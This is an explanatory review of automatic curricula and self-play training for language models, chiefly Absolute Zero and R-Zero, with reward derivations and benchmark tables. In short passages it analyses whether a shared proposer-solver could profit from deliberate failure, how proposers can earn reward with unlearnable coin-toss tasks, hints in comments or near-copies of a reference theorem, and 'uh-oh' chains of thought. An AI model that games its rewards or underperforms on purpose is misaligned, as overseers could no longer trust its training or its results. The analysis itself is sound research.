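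For pictures, the teacher skipped more and more examples as training went on and tended to keep the hard ones, while for film reviews it moved from easy examples to hard ones. A teacher trained with a simple network on digits also helped a much deeper network learn from photographs, so what it had learned wasn't specific to one student.

In another experiment, the teacher's reward was the student's accuracy after 15 passes through the data. On film reviews, this teacher raised the final accuracy from 88.54% to 89.46%. A fixed rule that postponed hard examples reached 88.80%.

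### How long each teacher waits for its reward

The three systems differ greatly in how much training separates a choice from its reward:

| System | What the teacher chooses | Student updates before the reward | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves and colleagues | The task for one batch | 1 | That task |
| Matiisen and colleagues, addition | A mix of tasks for one step | 10 | Each task, for its own change |
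| Fan and colleagues | Which examples in a batch to keep | Up to the rest of the run, often thousands | Every decision in the run |

In the addition experiments, one step used 40,960 examples in batches of 4,096, or ten batches. In Fan and colleagues' 15-pass version, the teacher worked with 12,500 reviews in batches of 16, so its first decision could come up to 11,700 updates before the reward.

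The teacher's incentivized episode (Carlsmith's term) in *Learning to Teach* covers a student's run up to the point that determines the reward. Training can therefore reinforce an early choice that slows the student at first but helps it reach the threshold sooner. The incentive ends at that point because the next run begins with a new student. The method takes a lot of compute because each reward requires so much student training, and in the digits experiment the teacher needed about 50 runs. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) also counts a student's whole training run as one teacher episode, and it identifies the need to train many students as a central difficulty.

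Rewards that arrive sooner take less compute but miss more of a task's effects on the student. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions that together make it optimal to always choose the task with the most immediate expected progress: all tasks matter equally, training on one does not change the scores on others, and it does not change how much the student can learn later. The second condition rarely holds in a neural network, because all tasks share the same weights. Most methods also predict future progress from past progress, so they have no basis for choosing between two tasks that the student has never solved.

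Pappalardo and colleagues tried to fill these gaps by asking a language model, before training began, which tasks would help with others and when the student would be ready for each. The student was a smaller network that learned 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting. With this advice, the student succeeded in 79% of attempts to place a furnace and 44% of attempts to reach a dungeon. When the teacher used absolute learning progress alone, the rates were 0% and 2%.

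These comparisons somewhat overstate the new method's advantage. Only the target counted towards the objective, so the simpler teacher had no basis for choosing among the other 255 goals. When all goals counted equally, the advice sped up early learning a little but made almost no difference by the end. It had a lasting benefit only for a student that could reuse skills from one goal as steps towards another. That student succeeded in 31.3% of attempts with the advice and 25.5% without it.

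### Learning progress for language models

An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can have so many goals that testing it on each one takes too much computation. Recording results only for the goals it practises takes little computation but misses improvements on similar goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a second copy of the agent's language model to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal. They saved older versions of this predictor and estimated learning progress as the absolute difference between its current and past predictions. If the agent learns to grow one kind of plant, the predictor can raise its estimate for other plants without the agent being tested on them.

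Gaven and colleagues tested the method in a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible. After 500,000 episodes, it was the only method without expert help to reach a 90% success rate in every category of achievable goal. A teacher that used expert-defined goal groups learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group. On new goals, the predictor's average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and had to assume zero success on any it hadn't seen. The agent was a small, 248-million-parameter model, and the researchers advise against generalising their results to real-world settings.

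*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a bandit to larger models, choosing categories of reasoning problems with the same running average as the Online algorithm. The bandit's reward for "learning gain" is the average absolute advantage, not a measured improvement in the model's performance. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. Chen, Lu and colleagues chose this reward because larger advantages tend to produce larger changes to the weights.

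With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a share p of the attempts have an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and the rest have −p/√(p(1 − p)). The average absolute value is

2√(p(1 − p))

This score equals 1 when the model is right half the time and 0.6 when it is right nine times in ten. Like the score of Rutherford and colleagues, it depends only on the pass rate, so it is the same for guessing a coin toss as for a learnable task that the model gets right half the time.

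On a set of competition maths problems, the method raised accuracy from 7.5% with random selection to 10.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 13.8% to 17.5% for one with 7 billion. Random selection was slightly better for the larger model on some other tests. Chen and colleagues' program calculates the reward after updating the model, but it uses the model's attempts from before the update, so the reward doesn't measure the effect of that training.

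## Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves its own coding tasks

Chen and colleagues' bandit chose among kinds of existing problems. Zhao and colleagues had a model write the problems as well, an approach they call Absolute Zero. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), sets and solves tasks about short programs in Python, a language that can express any computation.

### Programs, inputs and outputs

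Every AZR task starts from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of the triplet and has to work out the rest.

| Task type | What the proposer writes | What the solver sees | What the solver must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The program and the input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an input | The program and the output | An input that produces the output |
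| Induction | Ten inputs and a message, for an existing program | Five input-output pairs and the message | A program that fits those pairs and five hidden ones |

In abduction, any input that gives the right output counts as correct, since several inputs may give the same output. In induction, a solver that only lists the answers it has seen fails on the hidden pairs. AZR puts no restrictions on the message, which can describe the program in words.

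Training starts from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. Before any weights change, the model writes a seed set of 256 triplets. These fill the initial task buffers, which store past tasks, with one buffer for each task type. Induction tasks take their programs from the buffers for the other two task types.

### One task from proposal to update

Suppose AZR needs a new deduction task. The prompt contains six random triplets from the deduction buffer and instructions to write a different program whose output takes several steps of reasoning to predict. One program in the paper finds the length of the longest stretch of a list with at most k different values. Imagine the model proposes this program with the list [1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1] and k = 2.

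Python then checks the proposal. The program must run without an error, return something, and give the same output when run twice. It must not use certain modules, such as those for random numbers or dates. This program returns 4, the length of the stretch 1, 2, 1, 2, and AZR adds the triplet to the deduction buffer.

The same model now attempts the task eight times as the solver. If three attempts give the correct answer, 4, the pass rate is 3/8 and the proposal earns 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. For its own training, the solver gives one answer, which earns 1 if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong but in the required format, and −1 if the format is wrong. A proposal that fails Python's checks also counts as badly formatted.

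Each training step uses 64 proposals and 64 answers for each of the three task types, or 384 responses in all. As in Chen and colleagues' method, an advantage is a reward minus a mean, divided by a standard deviation. AZR computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each combination of role and task type, which gives six baselines.

If the rewards for the 64 deduction proposals average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the example proposal has an advantage of 0.9. If half the deduction answers are correct and the rest are wrong but well formatted, the answers' rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.75. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one −1. With a single baseline for both, a good proposal might get a low advantage just because proposals tend to get lower rewards than answers.

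AZR then updates the shared weights using all 384 responses. The weights don't change between when the model writes a task and when its reward is set, so the reward can't reflect what the solver learns from the task.

### The learnability reward

Zhao and colleagues define the learnability reward as expected improvement but compute it from the current pass rate. For k correct attempts out of eight, the reward is

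r = 0 if k is 0 or 8, and r = 1 − k/8 otherwise

A proposed task receives a reward of 0.875 if one attempt is correct, 0.5 if four are, and 0 if eight or none are. A single lucky answer can therefore raise the reward from its lowest value to its highest.

The paper doesn't calculate which difficulty earns the most on average, but this follows from the formula. Let p be the solver's true pass rate, which eight attempts only estimate. The average of 1 − k/8 is 1 − p. This has to be corrected for the case where every attempt fails, in which 1 − k/8 would be 1 but AZR gives 0. That happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. When all eight succeed, 1 − k/8 is already 0. The expected reward is therefore

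E[r] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, so the peak is at p ≈ 0.26.

| True pass rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | almost 0 | 0.10 |

Tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time therefore earn the highest reward. This peak depends partly on the number of attempts per task. With 64 attempts instead of eight, it would be at about 6%, because the solver would rarely fail all 64. AZR's code may also be harsher than the formula. *CompassPlay* (2026), which reuses AZR's training setup to test a different proposer reward, describes a fixed penalty for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. With eight attempts, a penalty of 0.5 would move the peak to about 30%.

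The solver learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves, but between those extremes the pass rate is a much weaker guide to how much it will learn. A task that exercises a common technique earns the same reward as one that depends on an obscure quirk of Python if the solver gets them right equally often.

AZR bans random programs, but a deterministic program could still scramble its input with long arithmetic and return 0 or 1. A solver unable to follow the arithmetic would be right about half the time, so the proposal would earn a reward of about 0.5. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that learnability depends on the learner, since the same data can look structured to a strong model and random to a weaker one. *Tool-R0* (2026), which describes a similar system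 for teaching models to use software tools, lists among its limitations that a reward based on repeated attempts may match learnability imperfectly.

### Credit between the two roles

Because one model both proposes and solves the tasks, training might seem to encourage deliberate failure. If the solver can get a task right every time and does so, the proposer's reward is 0, but if the solver gets only one attempt in eight right, the proposer's reward is 0.875. Zhao and colleagues write the overall objective as the proposer's reward plus a constant λ times the solver's reward. Taken literally, with λ below 1, that sum is highest for this task when the solver fails seven attempts in eight.

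AZR's algorithm applies the proposer's reward only to the text of the proposal and rewards the solver's answer only for being correct, so it doesn't maximise the sum in this way. A deliberately wrong answer would lower the solver's reward without earning it any of the proposer's. The two rewards still tend to move in opposite directions during training, which Zhao and colleagues call mildly adversarial, but harder tasks are enough to explain this.

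The proposer can influence the solver through comments in its programs. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments before showing programs to the solver, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that some comments contain hints that make otherwise impossible tasks solvable. A hint that raises the solver's pass rate from zero to one in eight also raises the proposer's reward for that task, so training can reinforce giving such hints.

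### Old tasks in later prompts

AZR stores every valid triplet in a buffer, even if it earned no reward, and can use it as an example in a later prompt. It also reuses the stored programs in induction tasks, and when a step produces too few valid proposals, it fills the batch with old tasks.

These effects can last for much of a training run. If all 64 deduction proposals in each step are valid, the batch sizes imply that a task written at step 10 will appear as an example in about 16 prompts by step 200. A good example might lead the model to write better tasks, but AZR doesn't reward the old task for them, or penalize it if it turns out to be a harmful example.

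The buffer can still affect training. If the model imitates its examples, a style of task can persist from step to step even if nothing rewards its persistence. Zhao and colleagues tried favouring recent tasks when drawing examples, but they saw signs of collapse and returned to drawing them uniformly. They also tried filling the first buffer with programming problems from the website LeetCode instead of the model's own. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and maths scores ended lower.

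*Tempo-Zero* (2026) describes a later system for questions about video, in which rewards depend partly on a bank of past questions. Those questions can directly change the reward for a new one, whereas in AZR past tasks can affect a new task's reward only through the prompt or through what the model has learned.

### Benchmark gains

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, giving the coding average and the maths average equal weight. The gains were larger for larger models of the same family:

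| Starting model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 human-supplied problems. Self-play on coding tasks alone raised its maths average by 15.2 points. Several models trained on human-written maths problems still scored higher in maths, the best reaching 45.8% against AZR's 39.1%. On Llama, a method that used such problems gained 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for AZR. The AZR run on Llama also produced some worrying chains of thought, which the team called "uh-oh moments".

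Some of the improvement probably comes from drawing out skills the models already had. The general 7-billion-parameter base model scored 46.7% after its developers instruction-tuned it on over a million examples, and 46.8% after AZR training. Reaching that level without the examples is impressive, but ordinary training could produce a similar score.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this directly on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models. They measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. AZR's models did better than their starting models when k was small and worse when k was large. The difference at large k wasn't statistically significant, so AZR's models may not have lost any ability, but there was no sign that they could solve problems the starting models couldn't.

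Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that AZR can't escape this limit. Training reweights the answers that the model samples, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. The argument is weaker for real language models, which give almost every answer some tiny probability. For these models, they can bound only how much the total probability of very unlikely answers grows in one update, and that growth can compound over hundreds of updates.

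### How much training the proposer adds

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of AZR one at a time, using the general 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.8% before training:

| Version | Coding (%) | Maths (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| No training of the proposer role | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No past tasks in the proposer's prompts | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
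| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Without any reward for proposing, the model still gained 5.6 of the 7.0 points. Its proposals could still change, because the same weights produced the solver's answers. Zhao and colleagues concede that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor for now, and suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other. Removing past tasks from the prompts lowered the score by 3.0 points, about twice as much as removing the proposer's reward, although AZR never rewards a task for being a useful example. Each version has only one score, so the smaller differences could be partly noise.

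*CompassPlay* repeats the comparison with the 7-billion-parameter coding model. It includes three runs of AZR but only one in which the model trained just as a solver, and averages scores over the last quarter of a 200-step run. On three coding benchmarks, the starting model scored 46.6%, solver-only training brought it to 55.0%, and full AZR reached 56.9%. On five maths benchmarks, solver-only training reached 48.0% and full AZR 47.7%. Two of the coding benchmarks consist of AZR's own task types, predicting inputs and outputs. The reward for proposing therefore seems to help a little on tasks like those the proposer sets, with no visible benefit for maths.

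### Replacing the pass rate

*CompassPlay* replaces AZR's pass-rate formula with an estimate of what the solver would learn. The solver's gradient on a task gives the direction in which to change its weights so that it does better on that task. The new reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient on the proposed task and the average gradient on 32 human-written maths problems, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When the two directions are close, a small training step on the proposed task should also help with the maths problems. The proposer still has to write tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all.

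This raised average accuracy over AZR by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths. The proposer also got information about the target that AZR doesn't use, since the 32 problems come from outside and have worked solutions. Computing the gradients also takes time. After 60 GPU-hours the two methods were about level, and after 69 the new one led by about a point on coding and slightly less on maths. Like AZR's reward, the new reward depends on the solver's current weights and can be computed without first training the solver on the task.

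Rewarding a better estimate of learning can still lead the proposer to copy. In a theorem-proving version of the method, the proposer's prompt included the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the proposals that qualified for a reward were near-copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score kept that share below 0.5% from iteration 60 on.

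Estimating a model's progress can work better than measuring it directly. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) compares rewards for a program generator that supplies training data to a very small model (one million parameters). Rewarding the generator for a gradient-based estimate of the model's progress gave better results than rewarding it for the actual fall in the model's error.

### What the proposer learned to write

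AZR's proposer wrote more complex and varied programs as training went on, although its reward measured neither. When Zhao and colleagues added explicit rewards for variety, performance didn't change significantly.

As the solver improves, a proposer can keep its reward up only by writing harder tasks. To check whether the tasks did get harder, Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and gave them all to the 7-billion-parameter coding model as it was before and after AZR training. Later tasks had lower pass rates and led to longer answers. Since the same two models attempted every task, this shows that the tasks themselves became harder. It doesn't show that the reward was the cause, because proposals can also change when only the solver trains.

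Liu and colleagues say that Zhao and colleagues found the proposer tended to generate trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input. The original paper reports a narrower finding. Zhao and colleagues tried requiring new programs to build on earlier ones, hoping the programs would become progressively harder, but abandoned the idea because the model often just returned the earlier program's result. Liu and colleagues' broader concern is that self-play on a fixed model soon reaches a plateau without new information from outside. AZR's results offer some support for this. On benchmarks close to its training tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger models kept improving.

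*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that take many steps. Its proposer explores an environment, declares a task made up of subtasks, and then carries it out. During training, the average number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3, and exploration before declaring a task fell from about 14 turns to 7. The solver earns rewards for completing subtasks, so it can learn even when it fails the whole task. By the end, about 22% of its attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% when only complete success counted.

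Variety may become harder to sustain as AZR trains. Chae and colleagues tracked the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words. Entropy fell sharply, as it often does in reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell more slowly when the proposer role received no training, probably because the shared weights were then trained for only one role. Entropy stayed higher for proposals than for answers throughout.

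Finally, Chae and colleagues changed the difficulty that the reward favours. They kept the reward at 0 when all attempts succeeded or all failed, and otherwise used

r = 1 − 2 |pass rate − 0.5|

A task solved in four of eight attempts now receives a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, and a task solved in one of eight receives 0.25 instead of 0.875. Entropy hardly changed, and final validation accuracy was 2% lower. R-Zero had succeeded with a similarly shaped reward, so the researchers concluded that its gains must come from other parts of its design. A single comparison within AZR is weak evidence for that, because R-Zero also trains its proposer and solver as separate models.

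## R-Zero and its successors: a separate challenger aims for half-right answers

AZR checks answers by running a program, but most maths problems written in ordinary words can't be checked this way. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It also splits the two roles between separate models, a challenger that writes maths problems and a solver that answers them. Both start as copies of the same language model.

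### Two models trained in turn

Each iteration first trains the challenger while the solver's weights stay fixed. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match the most common one. After five updates, the challenger stops training and writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The program keeps a question if three to seven answers match the most common one, and records the most common answer as the question's label.

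The solver then trains on these questions for 15 updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples five answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the average of the five. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The next iteration starts from the updated solver and challenger.

Suppose five of the solver's ten answers to a question are 12, three are 15, and two are something else. The label is then 12. If the right answer is 15, training makes the solver more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 15. The challenger's prompt also asks it for an answer, but the published algorithm takes the label from the solver's vote alone.

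As in AZR, the solver's weights don't change between the challenger writing a question and being rewarded for it. R-Zero separates the reward from the solver's learning even further, because the solver trains on questions that the challenger writes after the challenger's own training has finished. The earlier questions, which earned the challenger its rewards, can affect the solver only by changing what the challenger writes later.

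### A reward for disagreement

Let p̂ be the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. A correctly formatted question earns the challenger

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5| − |C|/B)

Without the last term, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when three or seven do, and 0 when all ten do. Chae and colleagues used the same curve in their AZR experiment, but applied it to the number of correct answers. Here, a question that the solver always gets wrong in the same way earns 0, as does one the solver has mastered.

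The last term is a repetition penalty. The program clusters questions with similar wording and subtracts |C|/B from each question's reward, where |C| is the size of the question's cluster and B is the number of questions in the batch. If 32 questions in a batch of 128 are near-copies, each loses 0.25, while a question unlike any other loses less than 0.01. The program compares only wording, and only within a batch, so the challenger can reword a problem or repeat it in a later batch without increasing the penalty.

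A question that asks the solver to predict a coin toss earns a high reward, even though the solver can never learn to predict it. If the solver guesses at random, the more common of its two answers appears 6.2 times in ten on average. The question therefore earns about 0.75 before the penalty and has an 89% chance of passing the filter for the solver's training set.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with an earlier result that the solver's distance from an optimal policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the chance that an answer earns the reward and β is a constant of the training method. This lower bound is highest at p = 0.5, but the true distance could be greater at p = 0.1. The bound also describes how far the solver could move, which may differ from how far a few updates will move it.

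### How much the solver gained

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on four models and seven maths benchmarks. They also trained solvers on questions from a challenger that had received no training:

| Starting model | Before (%) | Untrained challenger (%) | R-Zero (%) | Absolute Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
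| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. For example, the abstract gives the smaller Qwen model a gain of 6.5 points, while this table implies 7.4.

Training the challenger accounts for 4.9 of those 7.4 points, but only 1.6 of the 5.1 points the larger Qwen model gained. In AZR, rewarding the proposer accounted for 1.4 of 7.0 points. The reward for proposing therefore seems to matter more in R-Zero, at least for the smaller model. Much of the reward's contribution depends on the repetition penalty, without which the smaller model reached only 45.8%, barely above its score with an untrained challenger.

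Most of the improvement came in the first iteration. According to the project page for *R-Zero*, which gives an early version of the results, the smaller Qwen model gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in that iteration, and the larger one gained 4.2 of its 5.5. By then the challenger had trained only against the original solver, so the two models could not yet have adapted to each other.

The gains partly carried over to general reasoning questions, where the smaller Qwen model's average rose from 26.3% to 31.2%. Absolute Zero did about as well as R-Zero on these questions with the larger Qwen model, and better with the smaller OctoThinker model.

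Training the smaller Qwen model on human-labelled maths problems brought its maths score to 49.0%, about the same as three iterations of R-Zero. Two iterations of R-Zero followed by training on the human-labelled problems brought it to 51.3%, but three iterations followed by the same training brought it to only 49.6%.

### Self-made labels become less accurate

To check whether the challenger's questions were getting harder, Huang and colleagues took 200 from each of the first three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver from the end of the first iteration scored 59% on the first set, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. The accuracy of the labels also fell, from 79% to 69% and then 63%.

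A separate check with Gemini as the judge gave lower figures and covered a fourth iteration:

| Iteration | Maths score, two models (%) | Correct labels, two models (%) | Maths score, one shared model (%) | Correct labels, one shared model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

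Either judge could be wrong about hard questions, and the two judges differ by 14 points on the third iteration, but both show a steep decline. The filter can't prevent the decline because it keeps questions with the same level of agreement in every iteration, and five matching answers out of ten count the same whether they are right or wrong.

The solver's maths score fell in the fourth iteration but stayed above its starting level. Smaller models declined sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one iteration. Bad labels alone don't seem to explain the decline, because Huang and colleagues found no common level of label accuracy at which it began. The smallest model started to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. The researchers suggest that models may also lose variety or amplify their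 own biases when they train only on data they generated.

The last two columns of the table come from a version in which one model played both roles. It did worse than the version with a separate challenger in every iteration and peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. The worse results support Chae and colleagues' conclusion that R-Zero's success depends on more than its reward curve.

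Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested training a model on labels it made itself, without a task proposer. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which are which. Each puzzle has one solution that a program can check, and adding characters makes the puzzle harder. The model judged each of its own solutions several times, and training favoured those it usually judged correct over those it usually judged wrong.

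When a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on its own labels, its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round and 44.1% after three. It reached 44.8% when training moved from easy puzzles to harder ones, and 53.3% when it trained on true labels instead. On the hardest puzzles, which have six to eight characters, three rounds with its own labels raised accuracy from 10.3% to 19.7%, while one such round followed by a round with true labels raised it to 30.2%.

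The quality of the labels seems to depend on the model. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that gave itself feedback and revised its answers scored 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from judging its own work. These results may not transfer exactly to R-Zero, which gets its labels from a vote instead of a judge. But they suggest that better questions alone would not remove R-Zero's limits.

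### What a middling pass rate predicts

The most direct reason to favour tasks with a middling pass rate is that GRPO needs a group with both right and wrong answers. Otherwise, every answer's advantage is zero.

Suppose that the solver makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with probability p of being right. All eight are right with probability p⁸ and all eight are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. In every other case the group is mixed, so

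P(mixed group) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The same reasoning applies to groups of four:

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 4 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | R-Zero's reward, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
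| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The last column treats the pass rate as the share of answers that agree with the label. Raising the pass rate from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles R-Zero's reward, but with eight attempts it increases the chance of a usable group only from 0.90 to 0.99. This may be why Chae and colleagues saw so little change when they moved the peak of AZR's reward. The calculation is a good reason to avoid very easy and very hard tasks, but a weak reason to prefer a pass rate of exactly one half.

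When only some of the solver's answers to a question match its label, training always updates the solver, but the update may not be useful because the label can be wrong. In R-Zero's third iteration, between a third and a half of the labels were wrong, and those questions could change the solver's weights as much as correctly labeled ones.

### Tasks the solver always fails

A proposer's tasks can easily fall outside the useful range. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one model, the injector, inserts bugs into real software projects and another, the student, tries to repair them. Tests confirm that each bug breaks something and check whether each repair fixes it. The student made four attempts at each of 63 tasks. It failed every attempt on 47 tasks and succeeded every time on 3, leaving 13 with mixed results. The other 79% gave GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

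More attempts would help with some of these tasks. At a pass rate of 0.05, going from four attempts to eight raises the chance of a mixed group from 0.19 to 0.34, but doubles the number of repairs the student has to attempt. Liang and colleagues instead used a stronger, fixed model as a teacher. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts. They then trained the student for 12 steps to imitate some of the teacher's repairs and retested it on five tasks that it had always failed. On three of them, the student now passed some attempts and failed others.

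So a solver can still learn from a task with a pass rate of zero, but not by comparing its own attempts. Plappert and colleagues had used Alice's demonstrations for the same purpose with robots. The retest covered only five chosen tasks, but the student also did slightly better on real software problems, solving 204 of 722 instead of 195.

In the full system, the injector gets a reward for a valid bug if the task enters one of two training pools. The first, for imitation, contains tasks that the student always fails but the teacher solves at least half the time. The second, for reinforcement learning, contains tasks on which the student has mixed results and does worse than the teacher. The program fills this second pool after the student has trained on the teacher's repairs, so here the student's weights change between the injection of a bug and some of the rewards. The reward still depends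 on whether that one bug is suitably difficult for the student, and the injector gets nothing extra if the student improves more.

After three rounds, the student solved 31.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, up from 27.7% at the start. Self-play without a teacher reached 29.1%, and a simpler way of adding the teacher reached 29.9%. Scores varied by a little over a point between repeated tests, so the advantage over the simpler method is probably real but small.

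### Seed problems the solver mostly gets right

The chance of a mixed group is the same at a pass rate of 0.1 as at 0.9. But Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Question Begets Question*, found a large difference between the two sides of the range. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on problems in the style of AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all whole numbers. GPT-5-mini wrote the problems by altering existing ones, called seeds. It might reverse a question, for instance, turning a problem about counting an equation's solutions into one about finding an equation with exactly five. They did not train GPT-5-mini, so the experiment tests how to choose material for a proposer, not how to reward one.

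The solver attempted each problem 16 times. In the main run, the seeds were problems it got right in 8 to 15 attempts. Two further runs used seeds it got right in 1 to 7 attempts, or in 1 to 15. Each run had 20 rounds, with 300 new problems in each. Bao and colleagues then tested the solver on 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026:

| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original competition problems only | 11.5 |
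| Seeds right in 1–7 of 16 attempts | 11.4 |
| Seeds right in 1–15 of 16 attempts | 11.9 |
| Seeds right in 8–15 of 16 attempts | 16.5 |

These results don't show that a solver learns most from problems it mostly gets right, because in the main procedure the solver trained on half-right problems where it could. GPT-5-mini wrote several variants of each seed, and the program picked those that the solver got right closest to 8 times in 16. The seeds determined what kinds of half-right problems were available. Bao and colleagues think that variants of hard seeds were more often too hard for the solver to produce a mix of right and wrong answers.

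Part of the main run's advantage may also come from choosing problems the solver had improved on, rather than from difficulty itself. After each round, the solver attempted the problems again, and the program chose the next seeds from the new scores. A problem that the solver got right 6 times before training and 11 times afterwards became a seed in the main run. In the run with harder seeds, a problem became a seed only if the solver still got it wrong more than half the time after training on it. The main run therefore tended to build on problems that had responded to training, while the other run tended to build on problems that hadn't. This selection is only a rough measure of progress, because a coin-toss question would also pass about 60% of the time.

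The order of the problems also mattered. Shuffling the same 6,000 problems from the main run, instead of presenting them round by round, lowered the final score from 16.5% to 14.4%. A problem that suits the solver in round 15 may be too hard in round 2 and too easy in round 20. However, each figure comes from a single training run tested three times. The spread between tests was small, about half a point, but results could vary more between training runs.

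### Giving the challenger more to aim at

Several later systems keep the alternating loop but change the proposer's inputs or its reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human-written examples to the challenger's prompts and trains the solver on both human-written and generated problems of medium difficulty. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero is hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue, which have no single right answer. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

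*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the loop to questions that require a search engine. The proposer writes questions and answers with different numbers of "hops", the separate facts that the solver has to find and connect. Its reward uses the solver's feedback to favour challenging questions whose answers the program can verify. As the solver improves, the reward pushes the proposer towards longer chains of facts. Both models start from the same language model and use no human-written questions. Unlike R-Zero's models, they can get outside information from the search engine, so the proposer can ask about facts the solver doesn't already know.

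In *GASP*, the proposer works towards particular problems. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, started from AZR's method and collected 146 real programming problems that the model never solved in 100 attempts, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer sees one of these "goalposts" and writes an easier version, called a lemma. It then sees only the lemma and writes a harder version of that, called a lift. The two kinds of problem have different rewards:

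r_lemma = [4p(1 − p)]⁵ if 0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.7

r_lift = 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹ if 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.5

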